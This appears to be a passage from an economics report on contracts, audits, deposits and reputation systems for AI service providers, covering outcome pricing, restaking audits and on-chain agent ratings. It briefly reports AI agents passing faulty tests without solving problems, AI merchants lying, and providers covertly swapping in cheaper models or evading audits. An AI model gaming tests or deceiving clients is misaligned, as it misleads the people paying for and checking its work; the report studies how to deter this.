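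Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to six small open-weight models on two question sets. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 1B levelled off at an accuracy of 50% and Llama 3.2 3B at 82%. The researchers assumed that a token costs 0.005 with the smaller model and 0.020 with the larger one. Both models also use some tokens before they can give any answer.

| Provider's share | Model it chooses | Tokens per problem | Accuracy | Value left for the client |
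|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | 1B | 509 | 43% | 37.2 |
| Just under 36.7% | 1B | 695 | 47% | 30.0 |
| 36.7% | 3B | 592 | 70% | 44.6 |

Raising the provider's share from 13.7% to just under 36.7% leaves the client with less money. The provider works harder but still uses the small model, so accuracy improves by only 4 points. A slightly larger share makes the provider switch to the 3B model, and accuracy rises by 23 points. If the client could choose the 3B model itself and needed only to encourage effort, the best share would be 23%, and the client would keep 49.0. The provider's hidden choice of model therefore costs the client about 4.4.

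Some pairs of models have no switching point. If the provider had to choose between Llama 1B and a small DeepSeek reasoning model for the same problems, it would stay with Llama even if it were paid the full value of its work, because the DeepSeek model costs more per token and uses many tokens before it can answer. In another pair, the model with the higher price per token was always more profitable because it solved problems with fewer tokens.

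Sreenivas and Larson also let a learning algorithm play the provider, trying different models and token limits for 2,000 rounds and keeping what earned most. For the two Llama models, it learned to switch at a share of 40.9%, close to the predicted 36.7%, and most of the other pairings were about as close. This is evidence that a provider can find the profitable choice by trial and error. But the algorithm's only goal was profit, so the result doesn't show how an AI agent with other goals would respond. The researchers also chose most of the prices so that a switch would occur.

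The linear contract pays a share of the value of each solved problem. This is a form of payment per success, so the contract can fail in the same way if clients leave once they have one solution.

### Inspecting only when a cheap signal calls for it

Better measurements make contracts cheaper, but measuring costs money. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*. The good model costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the client, but only an inspection that costs 1 can show which model did the work. The client would pay 1 for the work and 1 for the inspection, and so gain nothing.

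Under an adaptive contract, the client first checks a cheap signal and pays for an inspection only when that signal makes it worthwhile. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues calculated such a contract for three OpenAI models answering general questions, aiming to make the provider use GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three. The cheap signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. The inspection compared the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the researchers assumed that an answer judged the better of the two was worth $2 to the client.

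In the best contract, the client inspects short answers and pays $0.47 for those that win the comparison, and pays $0.03 for long answers without inspecting them. This leaves the client with an average of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than the best contract without a second stage. Length helps because GPT-4o Mini, the cheapest model, tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o.

A client that uses length as a signal should expect the provider to control it. The calculation treats each model's typical length as fixed, but one sentence in a prompt can make a model write more or less. A provider could tell GPT-4o Mini to write at least 250 characters and collect $0.03 every time without facing an inspection. Whether this would pay better than honest work depends on the costs.

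Test results are harder to control. In a second example, the client tries a coding model on two tasks and can then test it on eight more. When testing is cheap, the best contract has the client run the extra tests after two successes. When testing is more expensive, the client runs them after two failures, and when it is very expensive, the client doesn't run them.

A client can save money by inspecting answers at random, but in theory there is no best contract, because the client can always save more by inspecting less often and paying more for each good answer it finds. Suppose a client inspects every answer and pays $1 for each good one. It could instead inspect one answer in a hundred and pay $100 if that one is good. The provider's average income would be the same, but the client would save 99% of the cost of inspection. Inspecting one answer in a million and paying $1 million would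 be cheaper still, though no real provider would accept such a gamble. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues restore a sensible solution by assuming either that an inspection can only reduce the payment, or that the client can't commit to a rate of inspection in advance and must be willing to inspect when the time comes.

### Bad measurements and unknown costs

Random errors in the quality measure make a contract more expensive, but it can still work. If the test for a fixed bug is wrong on one task in five, the measured gap between Opus and Sonnet shrinks from 11 points to 6.6, and the payment for a single task rises from $173 to $288.

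Gaming is worse because it can eliminate the gap. Some agents in Vaid's experiments wrote code that passed a faulty test without solving the problem. If a cheap model can pass this way as often as a good model passes by solving the problem, no payment will make the good model more profitable, and a larger payment would increase the reward for cheating.

The client's tasks may also differ from the benchmark. If a client sends bugs so hard that Opus fixes only half of them, an honest provider that runs Opus will get results that look like Sonnet's and lose payments it deserves. Providers would then have reason to refuse clients with hard tasks or charge them more. Saig and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks don't reflect the variety of real requests.

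If the client doesn't know how often the cheaper model succeeds, it can't calculate M. Velasevic and colleagues suggest a substitute for this case. The provider promises an average score, s₀, and the client updates a running total E after each result:

new E = E × (1 + λ × (s₀ − score)),

where λ sets how strongly each result counts. E rises when a score is below the promise and falls when it is above. With s₀ = 0.61 and λ = 0.46, E is the same as M for Opus and Sonnet, and values of λ close to this required only a slightly larger budget. The client can calculate E from the scores alone, but it still needs both models' success rates and costs to work out how large the payment should be.

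Clients rarely know a provider's costs. Saig and colleagues show that a client needs only an upper limit on what the provider could save, and can set the payment for that limit. If the client knows only that the saving is between $10 and $20, the budget will be at most twice what it could have been with exact knowledge. In their conversation example, not knowing the exact costs raised the lowest average payment by 15%, from $4.19 to $4.82 per million tokens. They report that the smallest budget rose by 1.7%, but the budgets they publish, $6.16 and $6.63, imply 7.6%.

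### Who can set the terms

A client also needs a provider that will accept the contract. Someone who pays $20 a month for a subscription can't negotiate a payment rule with OpenAI or Google. Velasevic and colleagues assume that the client has enough bargaining power or can join with others to get it. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, expect only large clients to get payment by results if a few firms come to dominate the market. But they also think client demand could lead providers to offer it to everyone.

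According to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* (2026), OpenAI has begun to let some major customers pay only when its AI succeeds at tasks such as handling customer support. Smaller firms can already buy customer service on similar terms at a published price. But when providers design the terms, they also choose how to measure success.

### Ninety-nine cents per resolved conversation

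Intercom, a customer-service software company, sells an AI agent called Fin that answers questions from its clients' customers. Clients pay $0.99 for each "outcome", usually a conversation that Fin has resolved. Fin's published terms define a resolution mainly by what the customer does after Fin answers.

| What happens after Fin's answer | Charge |
|---|---|
| The customer writes something like "That helped" | $0.99 |
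| The customer says nothing for 24 hours | $0.99 |
| The customer is frustrated and leaves without asking for more help | $0.99 |
| The customer asks for a person | Usually none |
| Fin detects frustration and passes the conversation to a person | None |
| The customer later returns to the same conversation for more help | Intercom cancels the charge |

Intercom's software thus decides whether an outcome occurred, and it counts silence as success. The customer knows best whether the answer helped but doesn't pay the bill and has little reason to report back. Intercom can still charge for some conversations in which the customer asks for a person. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, on Intercom's site, that a client can have Fin collect more information before it hands a customer over. If the customer asks for a person but doesn't supply that information, the conversation still counts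 as resolved.

Charging for conversations that customers abandon in silence weakens Intercom's incentive to use a better model. Suppose a cheap model solves the problem in 60% of conversations, and customers silently give up in another 20%. A better model solves 70%, and customers give up in only 10%. Intercom would bill for 80% of conversations in either case, so it would make more profit with the cheap model. Intercom reverses the charge if disappointed customers return to the same conversation, but its terms don't mention those who telephone instead or switch to another company.

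Even with perfect measurement, a fee of $0.99 per resolution may be too little to reward the best service. If a better model resolves two more conversations in every hundred, Intercom earns an extra $1.98, which covers the model only if it costs less than two cents more per conversation. If each resolution saves the client $5 of staff time, the same improvement saves the client $10 before the fee. Intercom also has to keep its clients, which gives it a reason to spend more than the fee alone would justify. Its terms give no evidence that it degrades the service.

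Fin's sales version has a more obvious conflict of interest. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin decides that a potential buyer meets the client's criteria and $0.99 when it decides that the buyer doesn't. The client sets the criteria, but Fin applies them, so Intercom's own product determines which price the client pays.

Intercom's competitor Zendesk measures success differently. Tutova reported in *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* (2026) that Zendesk charges $1.50 or $2 for an automated resolution, depending on whether the client buys in advance. The charge applies only after the customer has been silent for 72 hours and an AI evaluation has confirmed that the answer dealt with the problem. If the evaluation is accurate, this should exclude some of the customers who gave up. Prices under a newer Zendesk plan start at $0.99 per resolved issue, whether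 AI, a person or both resolved it. Zendesk earns the same when the client's own staff do the work, so this charge doesn't reward better AI.

Clients can check some of these decisions. Intercom lets them see every conversation that led to a charge, and a client could ask a random sample of the customers who went silent whether their problem was solved. If 30% said no, the real price per solved problem would be about $1.41 instead of $0.99. The client could use that figure to compare vendors, but Intercom would have a direct reason to lower it only if the contract based payment on the survey instead of on customers' silence.

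## When a seller can discard its identity: reputation, deposits and audits

An AI agent that sells services through an online account may be able to cheat its clients and start again with a new account, which would be hard for a company like Intercom or Zendesk. The basic reputation condition assumes that a seller caught cheating loses all its future profits, but a seller that can re-enter loses only what it would have earned while it rebuilds its reputation.

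The seller in the earlier example, with a profit of 10 per period and a discount factor of 0.9, could gain 60 by cheating once but would lose future profits worth 90. Now suppose it opens a new account, earns nothing for five periods and then has as much business as before. Cheating costs it only

10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵) = 36.9.

The seller ends up 23 ahead, so restart costs and penalties would have to add at least 23 to deter it. It can also cheat again as soon as it has recovered. A seller that cheats every sixth period earns 149 in today's money, compared with 100 for an honest one. The empty spell would have to last 11 periods to deter it on its own. A seller with a second account already in good standing might not have to wait at all.

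A fixed restart cost deters small sellers better than large ones. If the seller's business doubles, it gains 120 by cheating and loses 74, so it comes out 46 ahead. A registration fee of 25 would have been enough to keep it honest at its original size, but is too small after the business doubles.

### A reputation with two parts

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe a seller's reputation. F is the level of its rating, and M is the depth of the record behind the rating, so a seller with five stars from three clients has a high F and a low M. The seller attracts an amount of business v(F, M), which rises with both. In the numerical examples, v = √(F × M), so a seller with a perfect rating but no record attracts no business.

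In each period, the seller either stays honest or cheats. An honest seller earns a fee f on each unit of business and chooses a quality q, which costs more the higher it is. Its clients' ratings then change F:

new F = (1 − λ) × F + λ × s(q),

where s(q) is the rating that quality q earns and λ is the weight of new ratings. A seller that cheats takes a share θ of the value its clients have entrusted to it and pays a restart cost. It then continues from a penalised state, which in the examples is a new identity with F and M both at 0.01.

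Gatta and colleagues call the difference between the value of cheating now and the value of staying honest the seller's *temptation*:

temptation = (θ − f) × v − restart cost + value of the restarted business − value of the business it would have kept.

The last term is net of what the seller spends on quality. Cheating pays when the total is above zero.

### Why an established seller may be the most tempted

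A better reputation raises v, which increases both what the seller can take and what it would lose. If ratings change very slowly, the seller can treat v as fixed, and the comparison becomes simple. With a discount factor d, honest business is worth f/(1 − d) per unit of v, while cheating brings in θ per unit. Temptation therefore grows with reputation when

θ > f/(1 − d).

In the paper's baseline, a seller that cheats can take 70% of the value entrusted to it, while an honest seller earns a 6% fee. With a discount factor of 0.9, honest business is worth 0.60 per unit of entrusted value, less than the 0.70 from cheating. With a discount factor of 0.95, it is worth 1.20, and a better reputation makes the seller more reliable rather than less. The effect reverses at a discount factor of about 0.914, so a small difference in the seller's patience can change whether a good reputation makes it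 more reliable.

With the lower discount factor and the baseline restart cost of 0.05, cheating is profitable once v is above about 0.45. A seller with a rating of 0.9 cheats only when the depth of its record exceeds 0.22. Clients who look for a long record would then choose the sellers with the most reason to cheat.

Under this condition, raising the fee from 6% to 7% would be enough to stop temptation from growing with reputation, much as Klein and Leffler's price premium keeps firms honest. Escrow also helps, by reducing θ. Gatta and colleagues describe a proposed blockchain standard that locks the client's payment until an evaluator accepts the work, so the seller can't take the money and disappear.

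Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, on a grid of 300 rating levels and 300 record depths. The simple condition was almost exact when new ratings had a weight of 0.001. At weights of 0.1 and 0.2 it became unreliable, and temptation no longer always rose with reputation. An AI seller that completes thousands of jobs a day might build a reputation that quickly, so the simple condition could be unreliable in the markets where re-entry is easiest.

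### When the cheat keeps its old name

A seller that cheats doesn't always need a new identity. Suppose each new rating has a weight of 0.1 in the seller's overall rating, and cheating earns a 0, the lowest possible. A seller rated 0.9 then falls only to 0.81 and keeps its long record. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for a given value of future business, cheating is more attractive to an established seller under this rule than when it has to start again from nothing. In their numerical results, forcing a restart generally reduced the range of reputations at which cheating is profitable.

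A platform that has proof of fraud should close the account instead of averaging one bad rating into thousands of good ones. But if the platform lets the seller choose between keeping its old account and opening a new one, the seller will choose whichever is better for it, so easy re-entry can only help a seller that cheats.

### Adding a deposit

Gatta and colleagues then require the seller to put up a deposit that it loses if it cheats. The deposit is proportional to the seller's business, so unlike a fixed registration fee, the penalty grows with the amount the seller could take. The deposit is also costly for honest sellers, who can't use the money for anything else.

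With the baseline numbers, a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost of 3% per period for locked money, a deposit of about 8% of the seller's business makes honesty more profitable than cheating at every level of reputation, if ratings change slowly. A platform that ignored reputation and wanted to make cheating unprofitable within a single period would need a deposit of about 61%. The smaller deposit costs an honest seller 4% of its fee and the larger one 30%, so relying partly on reputation saves honest sellers most of the expense.

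If locked money costs the seller more per period than 1 − d, a larger deposit can make cheating more tempting for sellers with a lot of business, because it reduces their profits from honest work. Gatta and colleagues show that, when ratings change slowly, a larger deposit never makes an honest seller cheat as long as the seller's fee still covers the cost of the deposit. They leave open what happens when the fee doesn't cover that cost, in which case a platform could cause sellers to cheat by requiring too large a deposit.

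The opening example shows the same effect on a small scale. If locking up the deposit costs the seller 2% per period, the deposit has to be about 25 instead of 23, because that cost makes an honest business slightly less worth keeping.

### Honest sellers that do poor work

In this model, a seller is honest if it doesn't run off with its clients' money. An honest seller may still do bad work, which is the moral hazard that clients of AI services usually face. Gatta and colleagues examine that hazard separately, assuming that the seller never runs off.

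They find that a seller with a higher rating chooses lower quality, because improving its rating further would bring in less extra business. A seller with a deeper record chooses higher quality, because a good rating attracts more clients when more evidence supports it. A larger deposit lowers quality, because each new client is worth less to a seller that has to lock up more money to serve them.

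In the baseline case, a seller has the deepest possible record and a discount factor of 0.95, and new ratings have a weight of 0.1. Its quality settles at about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is the best it could provide. A deposit of 30% of its business, with locked money costing 5% per period, lowers quality to 0.13. The speed of the ratings matters much more. If new ratings have a weight of only 0.001, quality settles at 0.02, because good work would take too long to pay off.

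These figures depend on costs that Gatta and colleagues chose for illustration. The direction of the deposit's effect depends less on those costs. It arises because the seller forfeits its deposit for theft but not for careless work. A deposit can protect quality only if someone checks the work and takes money from the seller when it falls short.

### Random audits

Several services that run AI models have adopted this approach. A provider puts up a deposit and promises to use a particular model, and a verifier repeats a random sample of its jobs to see whether the answers match. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) analyses services that use restaking, where the deposit is cryptocurrency that also secures other services.

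The usual test of such a system looks at one job at a time. Cheating doesn't pay if

audit probability × share confiscated × deposit ≥ saving from cheating.

Suppose a provider saves $0.002 per request by running a cheaper model. The verifier audits 1% of requests, and a provider that fails an audit loses 10% of its deposit. The deposit must then be at least

$0.002/(0.01 × 0.10) = $2.

A failed audit costs the provider $0.20, 100 times what it saved by cheating on that request. The fine has to be this large because 99 out of 100 requests it cheats on go unaudited.

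Like a truth warrant, this deposit deters even a provider that plans to disappear, as long as the provider can't withdraw the money before the audits end.

### A deposit that shrinks with every fine

Shang and colleagues show that a system can pass this test and still reward a provider that cheats repeatedly. After the first failed audit, the deposit falls from $2 to $1.80, so the next fine is $0.18. The provider still saves $0.002 each time it cheats, but the expected fine per request is now $0.0018. After 1,000 cheated requests, it has saved $2 and lost an average of $1.26. After 10,000, it has saved $20 and lost at most its $2 deposit.

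To make constant cheating unprofitable in the long run, the deposit has to be larger by a factor of

1 + d × audit probability × share confiscated/(1 − d).

Shang and colleagues treat a day as one round, in which the provider decides once whether to cheat and faces at most one audit. With a discount factor of 0.95 per day, the required deposit rises only from $2 to $2.04. But a busy provider makes this decision for every request. If it handles 1,000 requests a day and loses 10% of what remains after each failed audit, the same formula multiplies the deposit by 20.5, to $41. Over its expected time in business, the provider could save about $39 in today's money by cheating, which a $2 deposit can't outweigh.

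The paper also estimates how much a provider could gain by cheating in three existing systems: 5.4% to 8.2% in EigenAI, 2.6% to 3.9% in VeriLLM and 1.5% to 2.5% in Sertn AVS. These figures are calculated from published settings, not from observed cheating, and they are hard to reconcile with the paper's own theorem. Shang and colleagues put deposits at 1,000 or more times a provider's reward per round. With EigenAI's 1% audit rate and 20% confiscation rate, the expected fine would be at least twice the reward, while cheating saves at most 0.4 times the reward. The deposit would then be large enough to deter cheating even in repeated play. If the deposit only just passed the one-round test, their formula would give a gain of about 0.9% when cheating saves a quarter of the reward.

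Expelling a provider whose deposit has run low helps only if the provider can't come back. Suppose a provider is expelled once it has lost 90% of its $2 deposit. This takes 22 failed audits, or about 2,200 requests on which it cheats, by which time it has saved $4.40 and lost $1.80. If it can register again with another $2, it can repeat the process.

### Ways to keep the penalty from fading

Confiscating the whole deposit at the first failed audit solves the problem of the shrinking deposit. A deposit of $0.20 is then enough, because the provider loses all of it and its place in the market. In Shang and colleagues' simulations, this rule made every form of cheating highly unprofitable.

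Expelling providers after one failed audit would also hurt honest ones, because the same model can give slightly different answers on different hardware. An honest provider with 1,000 requests a day faces about ten audits a day. If 1% of audits wrongly find cheating, it would be expelled about every ten days. If it instead lost 10% of a $2 deposit, each mistake would cost it $0.20 and it would stay in business.

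Shang and colleagues propose a more gradual system. The audit rate rises when a provider's answers or response times look unusual, or when the provider disagrees with others. The share of the deposit confiscated rises with the estimated probability that the provider is a cheat. After a provider asks for its deposit back, the money remains partly at risk for a set period, such as 200 days.

The three parts together worked better than any one alone, but they didn't remove every profitable strategy. In simulations with a basic audit rate of 20% and a basic confiscation of 20%, the best steady cheating strategy still earned 2.9% more than honesty. This gain disappeared when basic confiscation rose to 30%. The system also depends on cheating leaving visible signs, so a substitute that closely imitates the promised model would attract few audits. In tests on open-weight Qwen models, cheaper substitutes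 were generally easier to detect, which means the providers that save the most by cheating would face the most audits.

Requiring providers to top up their deposits after each fine might be simpler. The deposit in the example would return to $2, and the expected fine would always match the saving. The platform could suspend any provider that didn't pay. Shang and colleagues don't test this option, and it wouldn't solve the problem of re-entry.

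### Who calculates and who checks

Both papers assume a seller that works out the most profitable plan over its whole future. In experiments, AI sellers have not behaved this way. In Lei and colleagues' market, sellers re-entered to clear bad ratings that had not reduced their sales, and Yang and colleagues' merchants kept lying while their sales fell. An agent may also have no future to plan for. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that agents by default keep no memory from one session to the next.

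The owner is more likely than the agent to calculate when to discard an identity. A person or firm that controls a hundred seller accounts can compare their earnings and decide when to abandon each one, even if no agent thinks beyond its current job. The models are therefore more convincing as descriptions of owners than of agents.

The audit condition assumes that verifiers check the work honestly. Repeating a job takes computing power, so a verifier who expects most providers to be honest could save money by approving them without checking. A provider could also bribe the verifier with up to $0.20 for each failed audit it hides. Shang and colleagues assume an honest verifier in their baseline, and they suggest using a group of verifiers with at least one honest member to protect against collusion. They leave the verifiers' own incentives as an open problem. Those incentives also create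 moral hazard, and if verifiers had to post a deposit, someone else would need to check their audits.

### The price that newcomers pay

Economists studied disposable identities long before AI agents had accounts. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model a large group of players who meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Each period, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them.

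If players can't change their names, they can punish cheats and cooperate with everyone else, including newcomers. But when players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer, so a group that welcomes newcomers also rewards cheats. The group could deter cheating by having everybody stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats. This works in theory, but in a large group somebody will soon cheat by mistake and end all cooperation.

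Friedman and Resnick find that newcomers have to "pay their dues". They cooperate with established players, who often cheat them in return. A player who keeps one name pays only once, while a player who cheats and changes names has to pay again. The average payoff per period is then

1 − α/(2 − α),

compared with 1 under permanent names. If a tenth of the players leave in each period, the loss is about 5%, or roughly half a point out of the ten that a player could expect to earn in total. If a quarter leave, the loss is 14%. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does substantially better in a large group where players sometimes make mistakes.

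In a market for AI services, newcomers might pay dues by charging less or accepting payment only after delivery. Honest firms that launch an agent for one short project would suffer most, since they have little time to recover the cost. Clients can also impose dues by limiting how much they entrust to an unknown seller. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes a payment system in which this limit depends on how much trust honest agents have extended, so a seller can't raise it by creating more accounts. The limit reduces how much a cheat can take, but it also means that a capable new provider has to start with small jobs. Friedman and Resnick found such slow starts less efficient than dues that go to established players, because nobody else receives what the newcomer loses.

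No single entry fee suits both rich and poor players. Suppose a player gains 1 by cheating once, and a wealthy player feels the loss of money only a hundredth as much as a poor one. A fee would have to be at least 100 to deter the wealthy player, and a poor player who expects to earn 10 in total would never pay that. A deposit is less of a barrier because honest players get it back, but Friedman and Resnick note that it requires a central authority to decide who has misbehaved. Poor players would also still have to find the money up front.

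### One name per owner

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once in a given market. An intermediary checks who the person is and certifies the pseudonym without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so that the signature appears on a letter the signer never reads. Other players can see that the pseudonym is the only one its owner can get in that market, but nobody can tell who the owner is. A player with a bad record can't return with a clean one, so newcomers no longer owe dues.

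A one-name limit could work for AI sellers if it applies to their owners. *AI Identity* notes that anyone with a model's files can run many copies, so a market can't enforce a rule of one name per agent without tying each agent to particular hardware. With one record per owner, the seller in the opening example would again lose 90 by cheating, more than the 60 it would gain, so the market wouldn't need a deposit or a lawsuit to deter it.

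A shared record also has drawbacks. If a firm has fifty agents, all of them might lose business because one is faulty. Someone also has to check identities, which takes time and excludes people without accepted documents. An owner can still evade the limit by paying other people to register.

### Finding someone to sue

Verified ownership can also let a cheated client seek compensation. A national system for AI agents in China hides the owner's identity from clients and platforms but lets the authorities trace it. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) described the system in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* before its launch, which was planned for the third quarter of 2026. Some of them work for participating organisations.

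The Ministry of Public Security verifies a person's identity and gives the State Information Center, another government body, a reference number in place of the name. The Center links that number to the person's agents but never learns who the person is, and the Ministry never learns which agents the person runs. An agent can prove to clients that it has a verified owner without revealing who that is. To trace the owner, a legal authority has to obtain the number from the Center and then the name from the Ministry.

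This system protects owners from companies better than it protects them from the state. He and his colleagues acknowledge that a government able to compel both bodies can identify anyone, and that officials may extend the system to new purposes. It also doesn't work across borders, and the registered owner may be a front for someone else. Registration is voluntary for now, but unregistered agents could lose access to services that demand proof of an owner.

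Such a system doesn't necessarily stop a cheating seller from re-entering the market. A person verified once can register many agents, and as He and colleagues describe the system, a client can't see whether a new agent's owner abandoned an old agent after cheating. By contrast, Friedman and Resnick's pseudonyms preserve the seller's record but don't help a victim find the owner. He and colleagues argue that a damaged reputation is no remedy for the person who was cheated. To both deter cheating and compensate victims, a market would need to combine the two designs.

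The law is also unsettled. *AI Identity* (April 2026) reports that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. NIST, the US standards agency, was still asking in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) which identity standards exist for agents and how to adapt them.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that even a traceable owner may be abroad, dead or too poor to pay. They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", run by AIs and owned by identifiable people. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate, and it would pay damages from its own assets. Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs to avoid harm because they need those assets, especially computing power, to achieve their goals. This assumes that the AIs have stable goals and respond to losses, which experiments with AI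 merchants give some reason to doubt. An owner could also set up an A-corp with almost no assets and abandon it like any other account, unless the law required a minimum amount of capital, which would work much like a deposit.

Legal liability doesn't have to be certain to deter cheating. In the opening example, restart costs and penalties had to add at least 23. A 40% chance of repaying the 60 would be enough, since it adds an expected penalty of 24. That threat could work against a seller that disappears with a large payment. Nobody will sue over $0.002, so the threat of a lawsuit can deter a provider from quietly running a cheaper model only if clients or a regulator can combine thousands of small losses into one case.

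## Public ratings of AI agents on blockchains

Lawsuits help only after a client has lost money. To choose a provider beforehand, a client needs to know how the provider treated others, but agents that work across many companies have no common platform to keep that record. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed keeping it on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain so that no single company can delete or rewrite entries. The standard is still a draft, but programs that follow it have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. By October, owners had registered more than 550,000 identities for AI agents on blockchains, according to *AgentValve*.

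### Identity, reputation and validation

ERC-8004 has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes the agent's services and how to reach it. The number is a token that the owner can transfer. An owner can therefore sell an old identity along with its good ratings (Singh, 2026, *What is ERC-8004?*).

The reputation registry stores ratings. Any account can rate almost any agent by paying a transaction fee. A rating is a number with up to two labels, such as "uptime", and the reviewer can attach a file with evidence, such as proof of payment. The registry has no official score, so each client decides which reviewers and labels to count.

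The validation registry is meant to record independent checks, such as a validator repeating a job at an agent's request and publishing a verdict. These checks would address hidden effort most directly, but clients can't use them yet. Singh reports that the developers withdrew the registry for rework, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working version on the three blockchains it studied.

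### Payments and escrow

Agents often pay each other through x402, a separate system for small online payments. A client's program requests a service, the provider's server replies with a price, and the client repeats the request with a signed payment attached. An intermediary then records the payment on a blockchain. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted 66 million such payments, worth $6.1 million in total, between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The average payment was about nine cents and the median was one cent.

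An x402 payment leaves a public receipt, which a reviewer can attach to a rating. The receipt shows that a payment was made, but not how good the work was.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for larger jobs that does involve a judgement of quality. The client locks the payment in escrow, the provider submits the work, and an evaluator named at the start either releases the money or returns it to the client. It also recommends turning these outcomes into ERC-8004 ratings, so that a completed job counts in the provider's favour.

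Escrow protects the client, but it can put an honest provider at risk. The client may name itself as the evaluator, then reject good work and get its money back. The client can also reclaim the money if the evaluator does nothing before the deadline. An independent evaluator would help, but Ramji and colleagues note that evaluators' fees and minimum charges, such as $1, far exceed a typical one-cent payment.

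### Rating yourself from a second account

The reputation registry's only rule against fake ratings bars an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it. The software enforces this by checking the account that submits the rating. An owner can get round the rule by opening another account, sending it a little money for fees and rating the agent from there.

An earlier draft on Ethereum's site also required the agent to authorise each reviewer. Owners could still have reviewed their own agents by authorising extra accounts of their own, and the designers acknowledged that fake agents could build up a reputation this way. The version now in use doesn't have this requirement.

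### What the registries contained

Xiong and colleagues collected every entry in the identity and reputation registries on Ethereum, BNB Chain and Base. Their data run from the registries' launch on each chain, in late January or early February 2026, to 13 May. They also downloaded the files the entries linked to and examined transaction fees and x402 payments.

| | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
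| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with neither a payment proof nor a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
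| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registered agents offered nothing that a client could hire. The same sentence describing a trading agent appeared in the files of 49,187 agents, more than a quarter of all registrations. On Base, about 41% of the agents with ratings had no link to a file.

Reviewers might have paid for a service without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues also searched the payment records on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had made any payment of the kind x402 uses, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings.

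A rating without a payment can still be genuine. The service may have been free, or the reviewer may have paid from a different account. Some labels record only whether a service responds, which a monitoring program can check without buying anything.

Attaching a proof of payment doesn't make a rating genuine, because the registry doesn't verify the proof. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings with a claimed payment proof came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings without evidence. Even real receipts were hard to match to an agent, because 668 of the 669 ratings on Base with an x402 payment reference referred to payments into one shared escrow account.

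### What a shared first funder proves

A new account usually needs money from another account before it can pay transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's first money came from and flagged reviewers whose money led back to the same source. They excluded sources that were smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain).

A shared source is consistent with one person opening many accounts but doesn't prove it, because a cryptocurrency exchange may send first payments to thousands of unrelated customers. Xiong and colleagues describe no step that excludes exchanges' accounts. The method can also miss coordinated reviewers, because one person can fund each account from a different source. The true share of coordinated reviewers could therefore be higher or lower than the flagged share.

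The reviewers' behaviour is further evidence against some groups. On BNB Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings on that chain. They gave a score of 70 in 73% of these ratings. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no transactions afterwards. A single script very likely controlled all the accounts.

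Much of this activity doesn't look like promotion, though. For agents that also had ratings from unflagged reviewers, Xiong and colleagues compared scores with and without the flagged ratings. The flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, but lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Chain and 0.2 on Base.

### How one top score changes an average

Suppose a client hires only agents with an average rating of at least 90. An agent with a single rating of 85 falls short, but one extra rating of 100 lifts its average to 92.5. For an agent with n ratings and an average of m, the number of extra top scores it needs is

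n × (90 − m)/(100 − 90),

rounded up. This number is usually small because most agents have few ratings. Rated agents on Ethereum had an average of only two. Among agents rated on a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent on each chain needed just one more top score to reach 90. The median fee for submitting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Chain and $0.0027 on Base.

An attacker can do even more because the registry doesn't limit ratings to between 0 and 100. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Honest reviewers can also distort an average, because some record an agent's revenue in dollars in the same field that others use for a score.

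These calculations apply to a client that averages every rating. The standard's designers warn against this and expect clients to count only reviewers they trust. But a client new to the market doesn't know which reviewers to trust, and Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to assess reviewers don't exist yet.

### Fake ratings and poor work

Fake ratings don't show that an agent does poor work. A good agent may buy praise to get its first clients, and a careless one may have only genuine ratings, from clients who didn't notice its poor work. The registries don't record how much computation an agent used or which model it ran, so they can't show how much effort it put in.

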